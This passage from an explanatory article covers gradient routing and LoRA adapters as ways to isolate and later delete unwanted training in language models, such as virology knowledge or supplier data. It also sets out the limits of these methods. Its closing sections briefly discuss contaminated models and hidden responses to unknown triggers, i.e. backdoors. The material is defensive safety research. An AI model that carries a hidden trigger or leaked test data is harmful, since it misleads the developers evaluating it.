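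Roland and colleagues compared routing with LoRA adapters on a frozen model that had trained on none of the four subjects. With complete labels, both methods performed about as well as training separate models on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, routing worked better. The researchers converted each model's loss into the share of ordinary training that would produce the same loss. On subjects the model should not know, this share was 60% for the routed model and 85% for both filtering and LoRA. The share doesn't approach zero even after good removal, because general training also helps a model predict specialist text.

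Routing can also work after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) describes routing into adapters on a frozen base, in models with 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. A developer can then delete the adapter for unwanted behaviour and keep what the model learned elsewhere, whereas a rollback would discard both.

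### What isolation cannot remove

All of these methods have to be in place before the harmful training. Adding an adapter later does not restore weights that ordinary fine-tuning has overwritten, and training cannot be replayed exactly if no log was kept. Freezing the base also preserves any contamination already in it.

Someone must then notice the damage. A developer who tested Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated Qwen model while the effect of the leaked questions was hidden might have judged the model uncontaminated and deleted the earlier checkpoints to save space. A model's response to an unknown trigger can stay hidden even longer.

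Locating the damage is a separate problem. Routing works when some labels are missing, but it still needs some correct ones, so it offers little protection against unexpected kinds of contamination. In Roland and colleagues' design, unlabelled text updates the shared weights and every module, so a new fault could end up in all of them.

Useful skills can also depend on more than one module. In the two-weight model, the input for a task that combines A and B is (1.6, 0.8), the sum of their inputs. The correct output is 1, which the weights (1, −0.75) produce. With a frozen base and an adapter for B, the model outputs 1.6 with the adapter off and 0.64 with it on. Neither is correct, because the model never learned the two tasks together. Overlap is also a problem when deleting a module. Some of what a model learns about viruses is ordinary biology, so deleting the virology module may remove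 some of that too.

Isolating training in smaller parts lets a developer remove bad training while losing less of the good. A company that buys data from 10 suppliers could train a separate adapter on each supplier's data and, if one supplier proved unreliable, delete only that adapter. But each adapter would learn from less data, and the company would have to make the adapters work together. In Roland and colleagues' tests, LoRA adapters generally did worse when several were active at once, while the routed modules, which had trained alongside a shared core, did not.
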